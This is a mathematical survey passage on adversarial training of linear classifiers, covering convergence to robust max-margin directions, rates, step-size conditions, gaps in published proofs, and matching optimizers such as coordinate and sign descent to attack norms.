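a_i = 0 wherever the second line is a strict inequality.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of the robust support vector machine program, which are the standard test for a solution to a constrained problem. Because the program is convex, only its unique solution satisfies them. In the two-point dataset with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the attacked examples are (0.4, 0.15) and (0.4, 0.4). The first has the lower score under the weights (0.4, 0.15), and the weights are a multiple of that example alone, as the conditions require.

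This reasoning assumes that the direction converges. The actual proof doesn't, and works with the length of the path that the weights follow. The gradient's length is at least γ_{2,q}(ε)R(w), so a step of length s multiplies the loss by at most about exp(−γ_{2,q}(ε)s), and the errors in this approximation add up to a constant. The path is at least as long as ‖w_t‖_2. Since each example's loss is at most nR(w_t), every attacked score is at least

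γ_{2,q}(ε)‖w_t‖_2 − C − ln n,

where C doesn't depend on t. No vector of length ‖w_t‖_2 can have a lowest attacked score above γ_{2,q}(ε)‖w_t‖_2, so training comes within a constant of the best possible. Dividing by ‖w_t‖_2, which goes to infinity, shows that the robust margin of the normalized weights approaches γ_{2,q}(ε). Only u_{2,q}(ε) has that margin, so the direction converges to it.

Li and colleagues then state the rate

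1 − cos θ_t = O(ln n / ln t),

where θ_t is the angle between w_t and u_{2,q}(ε), but they omit the step from margins to angles. Feng and Paudice supply the missing inequality, that the lowest attacked score of any w is at most γ_{2,q}(ε) w·u_{2,q}(ε). It follows from the picture of balls around the data. The lowest attacked score is the minimum of w·x over the convex hull of the balls, and γ_{2,q}(ε)u_{2,q}(ε) is a point of that hull, the one nearest the origin. Combining the two bounds gives

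1 − cos θ_t ≤ (C + ln n) / (γ_{2,q}(ε)‖w_t‖_2),

and ‖w_t‖_2 grows at least as fast as ln t/γ_{2,q}(ε).

### Cosine and distance

The squared directional error is 2(1 − cos θ), so the theorem bounds the error itself by O(√(ln n / ln t)). Feng and Paudice restate this as O(1/√ln t) for a fixed dataset. This bound is weaker than the O(1/ln t) that Soudry and colleagues proved for clean training, because theirs applies to the error, while the theorem's O(ln n / ln t) applies to roughly half the squared error.

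Whether 1 − cos θ or the directional error falls like 1/ln t makes a large difference in practice. Suppose 1 − cos θ is 0.02 after a thousand steps, which corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees and a directional error of 0.2. Halving the error to 0.1 means cutting 1 − cos θ to 0.005. This takes 10^12 steps in total if 1 − cos θ falls like 1/ln t, but only 10^6 if the error does.

Both are upper bounds, so a weaker guarantee for adversarial training is not evidence that it is slower. For ℓ2 attacks, the bound on w_⊥ already gives an error of order 1/ln t. For ℓ∞ attacks, Feng and Paudice later proved a rate of ln ln t / ln t.

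### What the assumptions are for

| Assumption | Use in the proof |
|---|---|
| ε is below γ_q | Makes γ_{2,q}(ε) positive, so every update has a positive component along the limit |
| The loss has an exponential tail | Ties the size of the gradient to the loss, and lets the lowest scores dominate |
| The inner maximization is exact | Makes each update a gradient step on the robust loss |
| The support vectors span the space (ℓ2 attacks only) | Keeps w_⊥ bounded |
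| The step size is small | Makes the robust loss fall at every step |

Li and colleagues work with the exponential loss and say that the analysis extends to the logistic loss, which has the same tail. The proof would fail for a loss that falls like a power of the score, because an example with twice the lowest score would keep a fixed share of the gradient throughout training. The limit could then depend on examples far from the boundary.

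The spanning assumption excludes some ordinary datasets. In the two-point dataset, only (1/2, 1/4) is a support vector of u_2, and one vector can't span a plane. Spanning also doesn't guarantee that α is positive. The points (1, 0) and (1, 1) span the plane and are both support vectors of u_2 = (1, 0), but neither has a negative second coordinate, so α is 0. Li and colleagues cite a result that α is positive with probability 1 when the data come from a continuous distribution. Convergence itself requires neither spanning nor a positive α. The path-length argument doesn't use α, and with q = 2 it proves convergence to u_2 on any separable dataset, although with the slower guaranteed rate.

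The step-size condition for ℓ_q attacks is much harsher than the one for ℓ2 attacks. In d dimensions, Li and colleagues require η to be at most 1 and at most 1/M, where M is

[(1 + ε√d)² + ε d^(1+q/2) / ((q − 1)γ_{2,q}(ε))] · exp(ε√d − γ_{2,q}(ε)²).

Feng and Paudice point out that, at a fixed radius, the exponential makes the permitted step shrink like e^(−Θ(√d)). The factor d^(1+q/2) is also large, reaching 614,656 for q = 2 and 784 pixels. The separate theorem for ℓ2 attacks doesn't involve d.

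For q between 1 and 2, most of this comes from loose estimates. An attack in this range moves an example by at most ε in ℓ2 distance, rather than ε√d, and using this tighter bound removes the exponential dependence. The curvature of ‖w‖_p is then at most (p − 1)√d/‖w‖_2, so a step of order 1/√d is small enough when the other quantities are fixed.

Li and colleagues' proof has a gap for q above 2. The dual exponent p is then below 2, so the curvature of ‖w‖_p grows without bound as a single weight approaches zero. With q = 3 and weights (1, s), for example, the curvature in the second weight is about 0.5/√s for small positive s. The proof bounds this curvature as if every weight were as large as the largest one. Its lower bound on ‖w‖_2 doesn't help, since one weight can approach zero while the whole vector grows. The smoothness argument therefore establishes the theorem only for 1 < q ≤ 2.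 The convergence result still holds for larger q, because Feng and Paudice prove it for ℓ∞ attacks with any constant step size, using convexity instead of smoothness, and state that their proof extends to the other attack norms.

### ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks

At q = ∞ the robust loss has a kink wherever a weight is zero, and training may keep crossing it. Take a single example at (0.5, 0.25) with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, for which the limit direction is (1, 0). When the second weight is positive, the attack moves the example to (0.1, −0.15) and the update lowers that weight; when it is negative, the attack moves the example to (0.1, 0.65) and the update raises it. The weight keeps crossing zero, in steps that shrink as the loss falls.

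Li and colleagues avoid the kink by replacing each |w_j| with √(w_j² + κ) for a small κ > 0. The smoothed loss has bounded curvature relative to its size, and they prove that gradient descent on it converges in direction with the step size

η = 1 / (1 + 2ε/√κ)².

They then let κ go to zero and call it natural to conclude that ℓ∞ training converges to u_{2,∞}(ε). This doesn't prove convergence for any fixed step size on the true loss, because the permitted step size also goes to zero. With ε = 0.1, it is about 0.002 for κ = 10^(−4) and 2.5 × 10^(−7) for κ = 10^(−8). For the smoothed loss, the limit is exactly u_{2,∞}(ε) for every fixed κ, so κ doesn't need to go to zero. This is because smoothing adds at most √κ to each |w_j|, which is negligible once the weights are large.

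Their experiment suggests that the difficulty lies in the proof. On the four-point dataset, they trained against an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ_q attack with q = 1000, each for 500,000 steps of size 0.1. The two runs behaved similarly, even though the formula for M would have limited the step for q = 1000 to roughly 10^(−148).

For ℓ1 attacks, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, which has kinks where two weights tie for largest. Li and colleagues say only that a similar argument applies. Smoothing each |w_j| separately would not remove these kinks, so one would have to smooth the maximum itself or use the proof by Feng and Paudice.

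### A separate derivation, with a different radius for each example

Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, arrived at a closely related result for ℓ2 attacks. In their setting each example has its own radius ε_i, so the attacker may disturb some examples more than others or leave some of them alone. Their "Robust Max-margin" classifier solves

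minimize ‖w‖_2 subject to y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 + ε_i‖w‖_2 for every i.

With equal radii, the solution is the ordinary max-margin classifier multiplied by 1/(1 − ε/γ_2), so its direction is still u_2. Unequal radii can change the direction. Suppose the points (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are both labelled +1. Without an attack, the limit direction is (0, 1), and both points are at distance 1 from the boundary. If the first point has radius 0.5 and the second has radius 0, the robust max-margin direction is (0.25, 0.97). The first point is then 1.22 from the boundary and the second 0.72, so a worst-case attack leaves both at distance 0.72.

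Salehi and Hassibi show that a solution exists if the largest radius is below γ_2. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, γ_2 is 1, but a robust margin of 0.2 would remain even if the first point had a radius of 1.2.

The convergence proof for adversarial training follows the one by Soudry and colleagues for clean training, but replaces the ordinary max-margin solution with the robust one. It gives the same directional error of O(1/ln t). The central step, a bound on how much the remainder beyond the ln t term can grow at each iteration, is stated without proof.

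The assumptions differ from those of Li and colleagues in several ways. The loss may be any decreasing function with an exponential tail and a bounded second derivative, which includes the logistic loss but excludes the exponential loss. Training may start anywhere. The support vectors need not span the space, and the result holds for almost every dataset, meaning that data from a continuous distribution satisfy the conditions with probability 1. The step size must be below

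2 / (β(σ + ‖ε‖_2)²),

where β bounds the second derivative of the loss, σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix, and ‖ε‖_2 is the ℓ2 norm of the list of radii. This limit doesn't shrink exponentially with dimension.

In a paper submitted in March 2020, Salehi and Hassibi say they are the first to introduce this classifier and prove convergence to it. Li and colleagues had already circulated their proof for a common radius in 2019, so the new part is the separate radii. In one simulation with 30 examples in 10 dimensions and random radii, Salehi and Hassibi tracked the direction over 10^13 iterations and saw the predicted logarithmic slowdown. In another, they attacked 40% of 100 examples in 40 dimensions. The robust classifier made fewer errors on new data than the ordinary max-margin classifier when the perturbations were large, and about as many when they were small.

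## Choosing the attack radius: when adversarial training is faster

Under ℓ2 attacks, training converges to u_2 at every radius below γ_2, so the radius affects only how fast it converges. Li and colleagues found that adversarial training can approach u_2 much faster than clean training if the radius is close enough to γ_2.

Write g for the gap γ_2 − ε, and r for the length of the weights along u_2. Under attack, the examples nearest the boundary have a score of about gr. The robust loss is then about e^(−gr), and a step of size η adds about ηg·e^(−gr) to r. Starting from zero, this gives

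r ≈ ln(1 + ηg²t) / g

after t steps. Clean training follows the same formula with g = γ_2. The attack keeps the scores low while the weights grow, so the gradient shrinks more slowly and the weights get longer. The part of the weights perpendicular to u_2 stays bounded, so longer weights mean a smaller directional error. For γ_2 = 1 and η = 0.1, the formula gives these lengths:

| Radius ε | Length after 10^4 steps | Length after 10^6 steps |
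|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 20.3 |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 69.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 239.8 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 95.3 |

At a fixed radius, the length r eventually grows like (ln t)/g, which is faster than in clean training by a constant factor of γ_2/g. At ε = 0.9 this factor is 10, although the ratio of the lengths has only reached 6 after a million steps. Because the growth is logarithmic, even a constant factor can save many steps. Clean training takes about 630,000 steps to reach the length that training at ε = 0.5 reaches in 10,000.

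A radius very close to γ_2 is worse for a short run because the attacked examples have almost no component along u_2, so each step adds little. By this formula, the best gap for a run of T steps is 1.98/√(ηT), which gives a final length of 0.80√(ηT). Across separate runs, each with its radius chosen this way for its own T, the final length grows like √T instead of ln T, and the directional error falls like 1/√T. Within a single run at a fixed radius, growth eventually becomes logarithmic again.

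### A gap in the published theorem

Li and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 sets the gap to

γ_2 − ε = √(n^(1+1/α) ln T / (ηT))

and concludes that

1 − cos θ_T = O(n^((1+1/α)/2) K ln T / √(ηT)).

As before, K bounds the perpendicular part of the weights, and α measures how strongly the support vectors pull that part back. The proof relies on their Lemma 3.3, which gives a lower bound on the length of the weights:

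‖w_t‖_2 ≥ (1/g) · ln(ηg²t / (n^(1+1/α) ln² t)).

With the theorem's choice of gap, the expression inside the logarithm is 1/ln T at t = T. The logarithm is then −ln ln T, which is negative for any T above e, so the lemma gives no useful lower bound on the length. The proof in the appendix has ln² T where the theorem has ln T, but this doesn't repair the argument, because the expression inside the logarithm becomes exactly 1 and the lower bound is zero.

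An extra constant factor does repair it. If g² = e · n^(1+1/α) ln² T/(ηT), the logarithm equals 1, the lemma gives ‖w_T‖_2 ≥ 1/g, and the stated rate follows. (The printed lemma also omits constants inside the logarithm, including a factor of at least e^20 from its own proof, so a complete argument along these lines needs a larger multiple.)

A growth argument that Feng and Paudice use for ℓ∞ attacks gives a simpler and stronger repair. Let v = w·u_2. The vector γ_2u_2 is a weighted average of the examples, so some example has a clean score of at most γ_2v. Since ‖w‖_2 is at least v, the attacked score of that example is at most gv. The robust loss is therefore at least e^(−gv)/n, and each step adds at least ηg·e^(−gv)/n to v. Because e^x − 1 ≥ x, the quantity e^(gv) rises by at least ηg²/n per step, and so

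‖w_T‖_2 ≥ ln(1 + ηg²T/n) / g.

Setting g = √(n/(ηT)) makes the length at least 0.69√(ηT/n). The sine of the angle to u_2 is then at most 1.44K√(n/(ηT)). This proves the 1/√T rate without the ln T factor and with √n in place of n^((1+1/α)/2).

The theorem states its rate for 1 − cos θ, but the same rate holds for the directional error, which is a stronger result. With the tighter bound K²/‖w‖_2², 1 − cos θ falls like 1/T up to logarithms, and the directional error falls like 1/√T. Li and colleagues already assume this stronger result when they estimate that adversarial training needs about n^(1+1/α)/δ² steps to bring the directional error down to δ. The theorem as printed would give only an estimate of order 1/δ⁴. For clean training, they estimate about n·exp(1/δ) steps.

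### Clean loss

For the exponential loss, the clean loss is e^(−ε‖w‖_2) times the robust loss, so it falls sharply when the weights grow faster. Li and colleagues state a bound on the clean loss of order exp(−μ√T/ln T), where μ depends on the step size, α and n, compared with 1/T for clean training. Their proof has the same gap as their proof of the theorem. The growth argument fills this gap too and gives a bound of exp(−0.69ε√(ηT/n)), up to a constant.

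A clean loss this small does not by itself show that the classifier is better, because scaling up the weights of any separating classifier also lowers the loss. The directional error or the margin is a better measure of progress towards u_2.

### What the faster rate requires

Setting the radius requires knowing γ_2 to within roughly the gap g = √(n/(ηT)), which is about 0.045 with 100 examples, a step size of 0.05 and a million steps. If γ_2 is 0.5, an estimate that is 10% too high would put the radius above γ_2, where the robust loss has a finite minimizer and the weights no longer grow without bound along u_2. A support vector machine solver can compute γ_2, but it also computes u_2, which would make training unnecessary. Normalizing the gradient steps avoids the problem, and *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) gives a rate of 1/t for the resulting margin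 gap.

The sample-size factor in the original theorem can also make the run impractically long. Suppose n = 100, α = 0.5, γ_2 = 0.5 and η = 0.05. Then n^(1+1/α) is a million, and even with the smallest repair above, the prescribed gap exceeds γ_2 until T reaches about 1.4 × 10^11, so the radius would be negative in shorter runs. With the gap √(n/(ηT)), the radius is positive once T exceeds 8,000.

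Most of that difference comes from the proof. Li and colleagues bound the loss from below using an arbitrary support vector. The perpendicular part of the weights may have raised that vector's score by as much as K, which introduces a factor of e^K and hence the n^(1/α). Feng and Paudice avoid this factor by using an example whose score the perpendicular part hasn't raised. K remains in the bound on the direction and is always above 20, so the guarantee is still loose.

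The robust loss is also higher when ε is close to γ_2. Its upper bound is of order ln² T/(ηTg²), so if the gap g shrinks with g² of order ln² T/T, as in the repaired theorem, the bound no longer falls as T grows. In the simple formula for r, the loss itself also stops falling. It is 1/(1 + ηg²T) after T steps, which equals 0.20 at the best radius for every T. With the best radius for each T, a long run gets much closer to u_2 than a short one but doesn't end with a lower robust loss.

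Li and colleagues prove this speed-up only for ℓ2 attacks. Under an ℓ∞ attack, a larger radius usually also changes which classifier training converges to. Feng and Paudice show that the weights also grow faster under ℓ∞ attacks as γ_{2,∞}(ε) shrinks, but their initial bound on the perpendicular part grows at least as fast as 1/γ_{2,∞}(ε), which cancels the gain. Their results therefore don't establish a similar speed-up.

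### Reaching a given margin

Often we only need a classifier that withstands attacks of radius ε, even if it is far from u_2. Charles and colleagues study how many steps adversarial training with radius ε needs to reach an ℓ2 margin of ε. They begin with the Perceptron, an algorithm that looks at one example at a time and changes the weights only when it misclassifies that example.

Suppose all labels are +1 and no example is longer than 1. The adversarial version starts with w = 0 and checks each example after the worst ℓ2 perturbation. If the attacked score is zero or negative, the algorithm adds the attacked example z = x_i − εw/‖w‖_2 to w, or x_i itself when w = 0. Let N be the number of updates it has made.

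Each attacked example has a component of at least γ_2 − ε along u_2, so

‖w‖_2 ≥ w·u_2 ≥ N(γ_2 − ε).

An update changes the squared length of w by 2w·z + ‖z‖_2². The first term is at most zero, because the algorithm only updates when the attacked score w·z is not positive. The second is at most (1 + ε)². Hence

‖w‖_2² ≤ N(1 + ε)².

Combining the two bounds gives

N ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ_2 − ε))².

Once the updates stop, every example has a positive attacked score, and the margin is greater than ε. For γ_2 = 1, the bound grows from 9 updates at ε = 0.5 to 361 at ε = 0.9, but γ_2 can equal 1 only if every example is the same unit vector, and then one update is enough. If examples may have length up to B, the numerator becomes B + ε. With γ_2 = 1 and B = 3, the bound is 49 updates at ε = 0.5 and 1,521 at ε = 0.9.

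The bound covers only updates, not examples the algorithm checks without updating. It is independent of the number of examples, but it doesn't imply convergence to u_2, because the algorithm stops once every attacked score is positive.

Charles and colleagues extend the idea to gradient descent with the logistic loss. Starting from w = 0, they show that the robust loss is at most

1/t + (1/4 + ln² t/(γ_2 − ε)²) / (η(t − 1)).

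If the average loss falls to ln(2)/n, no single example can have a loss above ln 2, so every attacked score is at least zero and the margin is at least ε. For any exponent k > 1, this happens by step

max{C_k, (n / (η(γ_2 − ε)² ln 2))^k},

where C_k depends only on k and grows without bound as k approaches 1. The number of steps is thus polynomial in n and 1/(γ_2 − ε). Charles and colleagues summarize the dependence on the gap as (γ_2 − ε)^(−2k), setting aside the step size. The largest step their theorem permits is 1/(2ε/(γ_2 − ε) + (1 + ε)²), which itself shrinks in proportion to the gap as ε approaches γ_2. With that step, the dependence is (γ_2 − ε)^(−3k).

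They also prove a version for stochastic gradient descent, which attacks and trains on one randomly chosen example per step. The guarantee applies with high probability to the average of the weights over the run. The permitted step size doesn't shrink with the gap, but the bound still contains (γ_2 − ε)^(−3k).

### Clean training from a bad start

For comparison, Charles and colleagues give an example in which clean gradient descent takes exponentially long. There is one training example, (1, 0) with label +1, and training starts from the weights (0, c) with a step size of 1. The gradient has no component along the second coordinate, so the second weight stays at c forever. The first weight is at most ln(t + 1) after t steps. To reach a margin of ε, it must be at least εc/√(1 − ε²), so training needs

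t + 1 ≥ exp(εc/√(1 − ε²)).

The published theorem gives a larger bound, exp(c/(1 − ε)), but the last inequality in its proof is false. With c = 1 and ε = 0.9, that bound is more than 22,000 steps, while following the updates shows that the margin passes 0.9 after nine steps. The corrected bound is still exponential in c, but as ε approaches 1, its exponent grows like 1/√(1 − ε) rather than 1/(1 − ε).

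The contrast with adversarial training is also not quite like for like, because the polynomial bound assumes a start at zero. From zero, clean training on this example points along (1, 0) after one step. However, adversarial training is also much faster from the bad start. While the margin is below ε, the attacked score is negative, so the logistic loss gives the attacked example a weight of at least 1/2. Each step then adds at least (1 − ε²)/2 to the first weight, and the attack shrinks the second. For c of 1 or more, training reaches a margin of ε in at most about

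2εc / (1 − ε²)^(3/2)

steps. With c = 10 and ε = 0.9, this is 218 steps, against more than 900 million for clean training. The attack helps here because it gives the gradient a component that corrects the second weight, which the clean data never does.

### Refitting with an arbitrary separator

Adversarial examples alone don't guarantee fast progress. Charles and colleagues also study a procedure that attacks the training points at the current weights in each round, adds the results to all those from earlier rounds, and picks any linear classifier that gets every clean and attacked point right. Such a classifier always exists when ε is below γ_2, but there are many, and the procedure may pick a poor one.

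Their dataset consists of the point γ_2v, labelled +1, and the point −γ_2v, labelled −1, where v is a unit vector in d dimensions. Here u_2 is v itself. For any margin m up to ε, they show that the procedure may keep choosing classifiers of margin m for as many as

½ exp(c(d − 1)m² / (γ_2 + m)²)

rounds, where c is a positive constant.

To see why, consider unit weight vectors that all have a component of m/γ_2 along v, and therefore margin m. Attacking the classifier w_s moves the positive point to γ_2v − εw_s. A later classifier w_t gives this point a score of m − εw_t·w_s, which is positive whenever w_t·w_s is less than m/ε. Each attack therefore rules out only classifiers that point in roughly the same direction as its target. Pointing the rest of the weight vector in either direction along each coordinate axis perpendicular to v gives 2(d − 1) bad classifiers, and attacking one of them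 doesn't rule out any of the others. In high dimensions there can be exponentially many such classifiers, because random directions are nearly perpendicular.

This result is a worst case over the choice of classifier. A support vector machine solver would return v in the first round. Still, it shows that classifying every past adversarial example correctly need not produce a large margin, even after many rounds. Gradient descent keeps no past examples, but each update has a positive component along u_2, and these components accumulate.

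### Experiments with linear classifiers

Charles and colleagues compared clean and adversarial logistic regression on two datasets. The first was synthetic. They drew 50 points from each of two circles of radius 1, centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and gave each circle its own label. They added the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) so that γ_2 is exactly 1. They set the starting weights to (0, 1), perpendicular to u_2, to test how well each method corrects a bad start. The second dataset was the setosa and virginica classes of the Iris flower data, for which γ_2 is about 1.22. For Iris, they drew the starting weights from a standard normal distribution.

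The experiments on both datasets used ℓ2 radii of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with both full gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent using one random example per step. The stochastic runs were repeated 5 times on the synthetic data and 9 times on Iris. For each radius, the step size was whichever of ten values between 0.1 and about 0.0002 gave the lowest robust loss after 500 iterations.

The adversarial runs quickly reached a margin equal to their radius and then slowed down. The slowdown fits the theory, because once all attacked scores are positive, the gradients begin to shrink and growth becomes logarithmic. Clean training generally took much longer to reach the same margins, and larger radii generally gave larger margins at any given iteration. Adversarial training also reduced the clean loss faster. The step size could differ between radii, so tuning may explain some of these differences.

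Li and colleagues compared clean and ℓ2 adversarial training on their four-point dataset, for which u_2 is (0, 1) and γ_2 is 1. They ran each for 25,000 steps, using a step size of 1 for clean training and a step size of 0.1 with ε = 0.95γ_2 for adversarial training. The robust loss in the adversarial run fell about as fast as the clean loss in the clean run. Compared with the clean run, the adversarial run had a far lower clean loss, its weights grew much faster, and its direction approached u_2 sooner. They describe the faster convergence in direction as the speed-up that Theorem 3.2 predicts.

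The run doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, however:

- The theorem assumes that no example is longer than 1, but these have lengths from 1.12 to 2.24.
- At this radius the step size may be at most 0.033, a third of the one they used. Rescaling the data to satisfy the length condition makes the excess larger, because the equivalent step size is then 0.5 and the limit 0.066.
- The gap of 0.05 doesn't follow the theorem's rule. With n = 4 and α = 0.5, the printed rule gives a gap of 0.51 for 25,000 steps, and the appendix's version gives 1.62, which is larger than γ_2 and so allows no radius at all.

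Lemma 3.3 gives a lower bound of about −139 on the length of the weights in this run. Feng and Paudice's growth argument gives a lower bound of 18.8, without requiring the length condition or the step-size limit.

A more precise estimate, which approximates the updates by a continuous path, gives final weights of length about 35 in the adversarial run and 10 in the clean run, with directional errors of about 0.03 and 0.11. The adversarial run is therefore nearly four times closer to u_2, even though the clean run had a step size ten times as large. The ratio between the errors would eventually reach 20 at this radius, but not within 25,000 steps. The clean losses differ far more, at about 3 × 10^(−16) in the adversarial run and 4 × 10^(−5) in the clean run.

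Both sets of experiments support the claim that a large fixed radius speeds up training, but neither tests the 1/√T rate for linear classifiers. Testing that rate would require runs of different lengths, with the radius set separately for each.

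## Choosing an optimizer that matches the attack norm

Gradient descent weighs the ℓ_q margin against the ℓ2 margin because each of its steps is the steepest one in the ℓ2 norm. Steepest descent in another norm brings a different margin into the balance. It picks the direction of unit norm that lowers the loss fastest and scales the step by the dual norm of the gradient. Besides gradient descent, two cases matter here:

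- Coordinate descent is steepest in ℓ1. It changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative.
- Sign descent is steepest in ℓ∞. It changes every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its derivative.

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, work out where all such methods end up under attack. Their Theorem 4.3 covers the exponential loss, any starting point and infinitesimal steps. For an ℓ_q attack and steepest descent in the ℓ_r norm, the ratio

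(min_i y_i w·x_i − ε‖w‖_p) / ‖w‖_r

converges to the largest value it can take, which we can call γ_{r,q}(ε). If only one direction attains that value, the weights converge to it. With r = 2 this is the robust max-margin direction u_{2,q}(ε), so the theorem extends the result of Li and colleagues to other optimizers, though only in continuous time.

### The duality step

The proof compares the gradient with the best classifier, as for gradient descent, but measures the gradient in a different norm. Let u be a vector with ‖u‖_r = 1 that attains γ_{r,q}(ε). As before, u gives every attacked example a score of at least γ_{r,q}(ε), so the robust loss R satisfies

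−∇R(w)·u ≥ γ_{r,q}(ε) R(w).

Because ‖u‖_r = 1, the left side is at most the dual norm of the gradient, ‖∇R(w)‖_{r*}, where 1/r + 1/r* = 1. Hence

‖∇R(w)‖_{r*} ≥ γ_{r,q}(ε) R(w).

Steepest descent in ℓ_r lowers the loss by ‖∇R‖_{r*} for each unit of ℓ_r distance it travels, so −ln R rises by at least γ_{r,q}(ε) per unit. The rest is the path-length argument for gradient descent, with distances measured in ℓ_r. For a start at w = 0, every attacked score is at least

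γ_{r,q}(ε)‖w_t‖_r − ln n.

Dividing by ‖w_t‖_r gives the theorem, provided that the weights grow without bound. Tsilivis and colleagues infer this growth from the loss being decreasing and bounded below, which isn't quite enough. The same inequality proves it, because R falls at a rate of at least γ_{r,q}(ε)²R², so R is at most 1/(1 + γ_{r,q}(ε)²t) and goes to zero. This argument requires ε < γ_q, although the theorem as stated also allows equality.

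### The matching rule

Suppose that r equals p, the dual exponent of the attack norm. The ratio in the theorem becomes

(min_i y_i w·x_i)/‖w‖_p − ε,

which is the ordinary ℓ_q margin minus a constant. The attack lowers every classifier's value by the same amount and leaves the ranking alone, so training converges to u_q at every radius below γ_q. (If several classifiers tie for the largest ℓ_q margin, the theorem guarantees that margin but doesn't determine which of them training approaches.) Gradient descent matches ℓ2 attacks, coordinate descent matches ℓ∞ attacks, and sign descent matches ℓ1 attacks.

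Coordinate descent suits an ℓ∞ attack because the attack does damage in proportion to ‖w‖_1, which coordinate descent keeps small. The last two pairings are easy to mix up because the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is proportional to the sign of the weights, which makes sign descent look like the natural match.

When r differs from p, training minimizes ‖w‖_r + λ‖w‖_p over the separators whose lowest clean score is 1. The earlier argument for gradient descent gives λ = ε/γ_{r,q}(ε), so a larger radius ε puts more weight on the attack's norm and generally changes the classifier that training converges to.

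The two-point dataset, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), shows the effect under ℓ∞ attacks. For ε below 1/4, each method minimizes its own norm subject to

(1/2 − ε)w_1 + (1/4 − ε)w_2 ≥ 1, with w_1, w_2 ≥ 0.

A unit of the first weight always contributes more to the left side than a unit of the second. Coordinate descent minimizes w_1 + w_2, so it uses only the first weight. Sign descent minimizes the larger of the two weights, so it makes them equal.

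| Method | Limit at ε = 0 | ℓ∞ margin | Limit at ε = 0.1 | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.417 | (0.4, 0.15) | 0.432 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 0.375 | (1, 1) | 0.375 |

Coordinate descent on the clean data does better than gradient descent on the attacked data, and here it points along (1, 0) after one step. Sign descent at ε = 0.1 does worse than gradient descent with no attack. The limit of sign descent is (1, 1) for ε up to 1/4 and (1, 0) for larger ε.

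The optimizer matters less as ε approaches γ_q. For any r, the limit withstands the attack used in training, so its ℓ_q margin lies between ε and γ_q. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that at ε = γ_q, any classifier that separates the perturbation balls is a max-margin classifier in every norm. They conclude that all the algorithms then return the same solution, but this is too strong because training at exactly that radius can fail to find a separator.

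### Coordinate descent with finite steps

The theorem assumes infinitesimal steps, and this assumption matters for coordinate descent. In the earlier example, with the single point (0.5, 0.25) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, the limit should be (1, 0). If coordinate descent starts at w = 0, with the slope of |w_j| taken as zero at w_j = 0, the first step raises the first weight. The attacked example is then (0.1, 0.25), so the second weight has the larger derivative and moves next. From then on, the attack changes the second feature to −0.15 or 0.65, depending on the sign of the second weight, while the first feature stays at 0.1. The second weight's derivative therefore remains larger in magnitude, so at any step size, coordinate descent keeps moving that weight back and forth across zero and never updates the first weight again.

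With infinitesimal steps, the second weight would stop at zero and the first would grow. An implementation can imitate this by having the attack cancel as much as possible of the derivative with respect to any weight that is zero. In the example, this makes the attacked second feature 0, so only the first weight moves. Gradient descent doesn't get stuck this way because it updates every weight at each step.

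The problem appears only at large radii, above 0.375 in this example. This may be why Tsilivis and colleagues found coordinate descent hard to run against strong attacks, on both linear models and networks. In their linear experiments, they made the step size inversely proportional to the robust loss, up to a cap.

### Getting an ℓ1 preference from gradient descent

One can also keep gradient descent and change how the weights are written. A diagonal linear network computes the same function w·x, but with

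w_j = a_j² − b_j²,

and trains a and b instead of w. The model can represent exactly the same classifiers as before. Gradient descent now favours a small ℓ2 norm of (a, b), however. For a given w_j, the smallest possible value of a_j² + b_j² is |w_j|, which it reaches when one of the two parameters is zero. Minimizing the squared ℓ2 norm of the parameters is therefore the same as minimizing ‖w‖_1, and the attack constraints depend only on w. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the best solution of this problem is u_∞ at every admissible radius.

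The preference also shows in the updates. In continuous time, w_j changes at a rate of 4(a_j² + b_j²) times the negative derivative of the loss with respect to w_j, so large weights respond more strongly than small ones. This favours solutions with a few large weights, but the small weights can take a long time to become negligible. On the clean two-point dataset, the ratio of the second weight to the first eventually shrinks only like 1/√(ln t). With an attack of radius 0.1, it shrinks faster, like (ln t)^(−5/8). A small initial scale helps at the start, which is why Tsilivis and colleagues used one.

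Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, if the robust loss goes to zero, the parameters converge in direction to a point satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. This is weaker than convergence to u_∞, because the problem in a and b isn't convex and such a point need not be the best solution. On the two-point dataset, the classifier (0, 1) also satisfies the conditions, with a_1 = b_1 = 0, but its ℓ∞ margin is only 0.25. Training ends there if a_1 and b_1 start at exactly zero, because their gradients stay zero. Tsilivis and colleagues start every parameter at the same positive value, and they expect that global optimality can be proved, but they leave the proof open. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) describes stationary points as the usual guarantee for steepest descent on homogeneous networks, whose output scales as a fixed power of the parameters.

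Writing a linear model in a different form can change the norm in which training makes it most robust. Faghri and colleagues show that a linear network with one convolutional layer followed by an ordinary linear layer, trained on clean data with plain gradient descent, converges to the classifier most robust to perturbations with bounded Fourier coefficients. This holds for almost all separable datasets, under conditions on the step size and on convergence.

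### What is left for adversarial training to do

The matching rule also holds at ε = 0, so a matched optimizer can reach u_q without the attack. Faghri and colleagues made this argument in 2021, three years before Theorem 4.3. They built on Gunasekar and colleagues, who proved in 2018 that steepest descent on clean data maximizes the lowest score divided by the optimizer's norm of the weights. That quotient is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point, measured in the dual norm. Clean training by coordinate descent, gradient descent or sign descent therefore yields the linear classifier most robust to ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks respectively. The 2018 theorem allows finite steps below a known bound, and clean coordinate descent has no kinks where it could get stuck.

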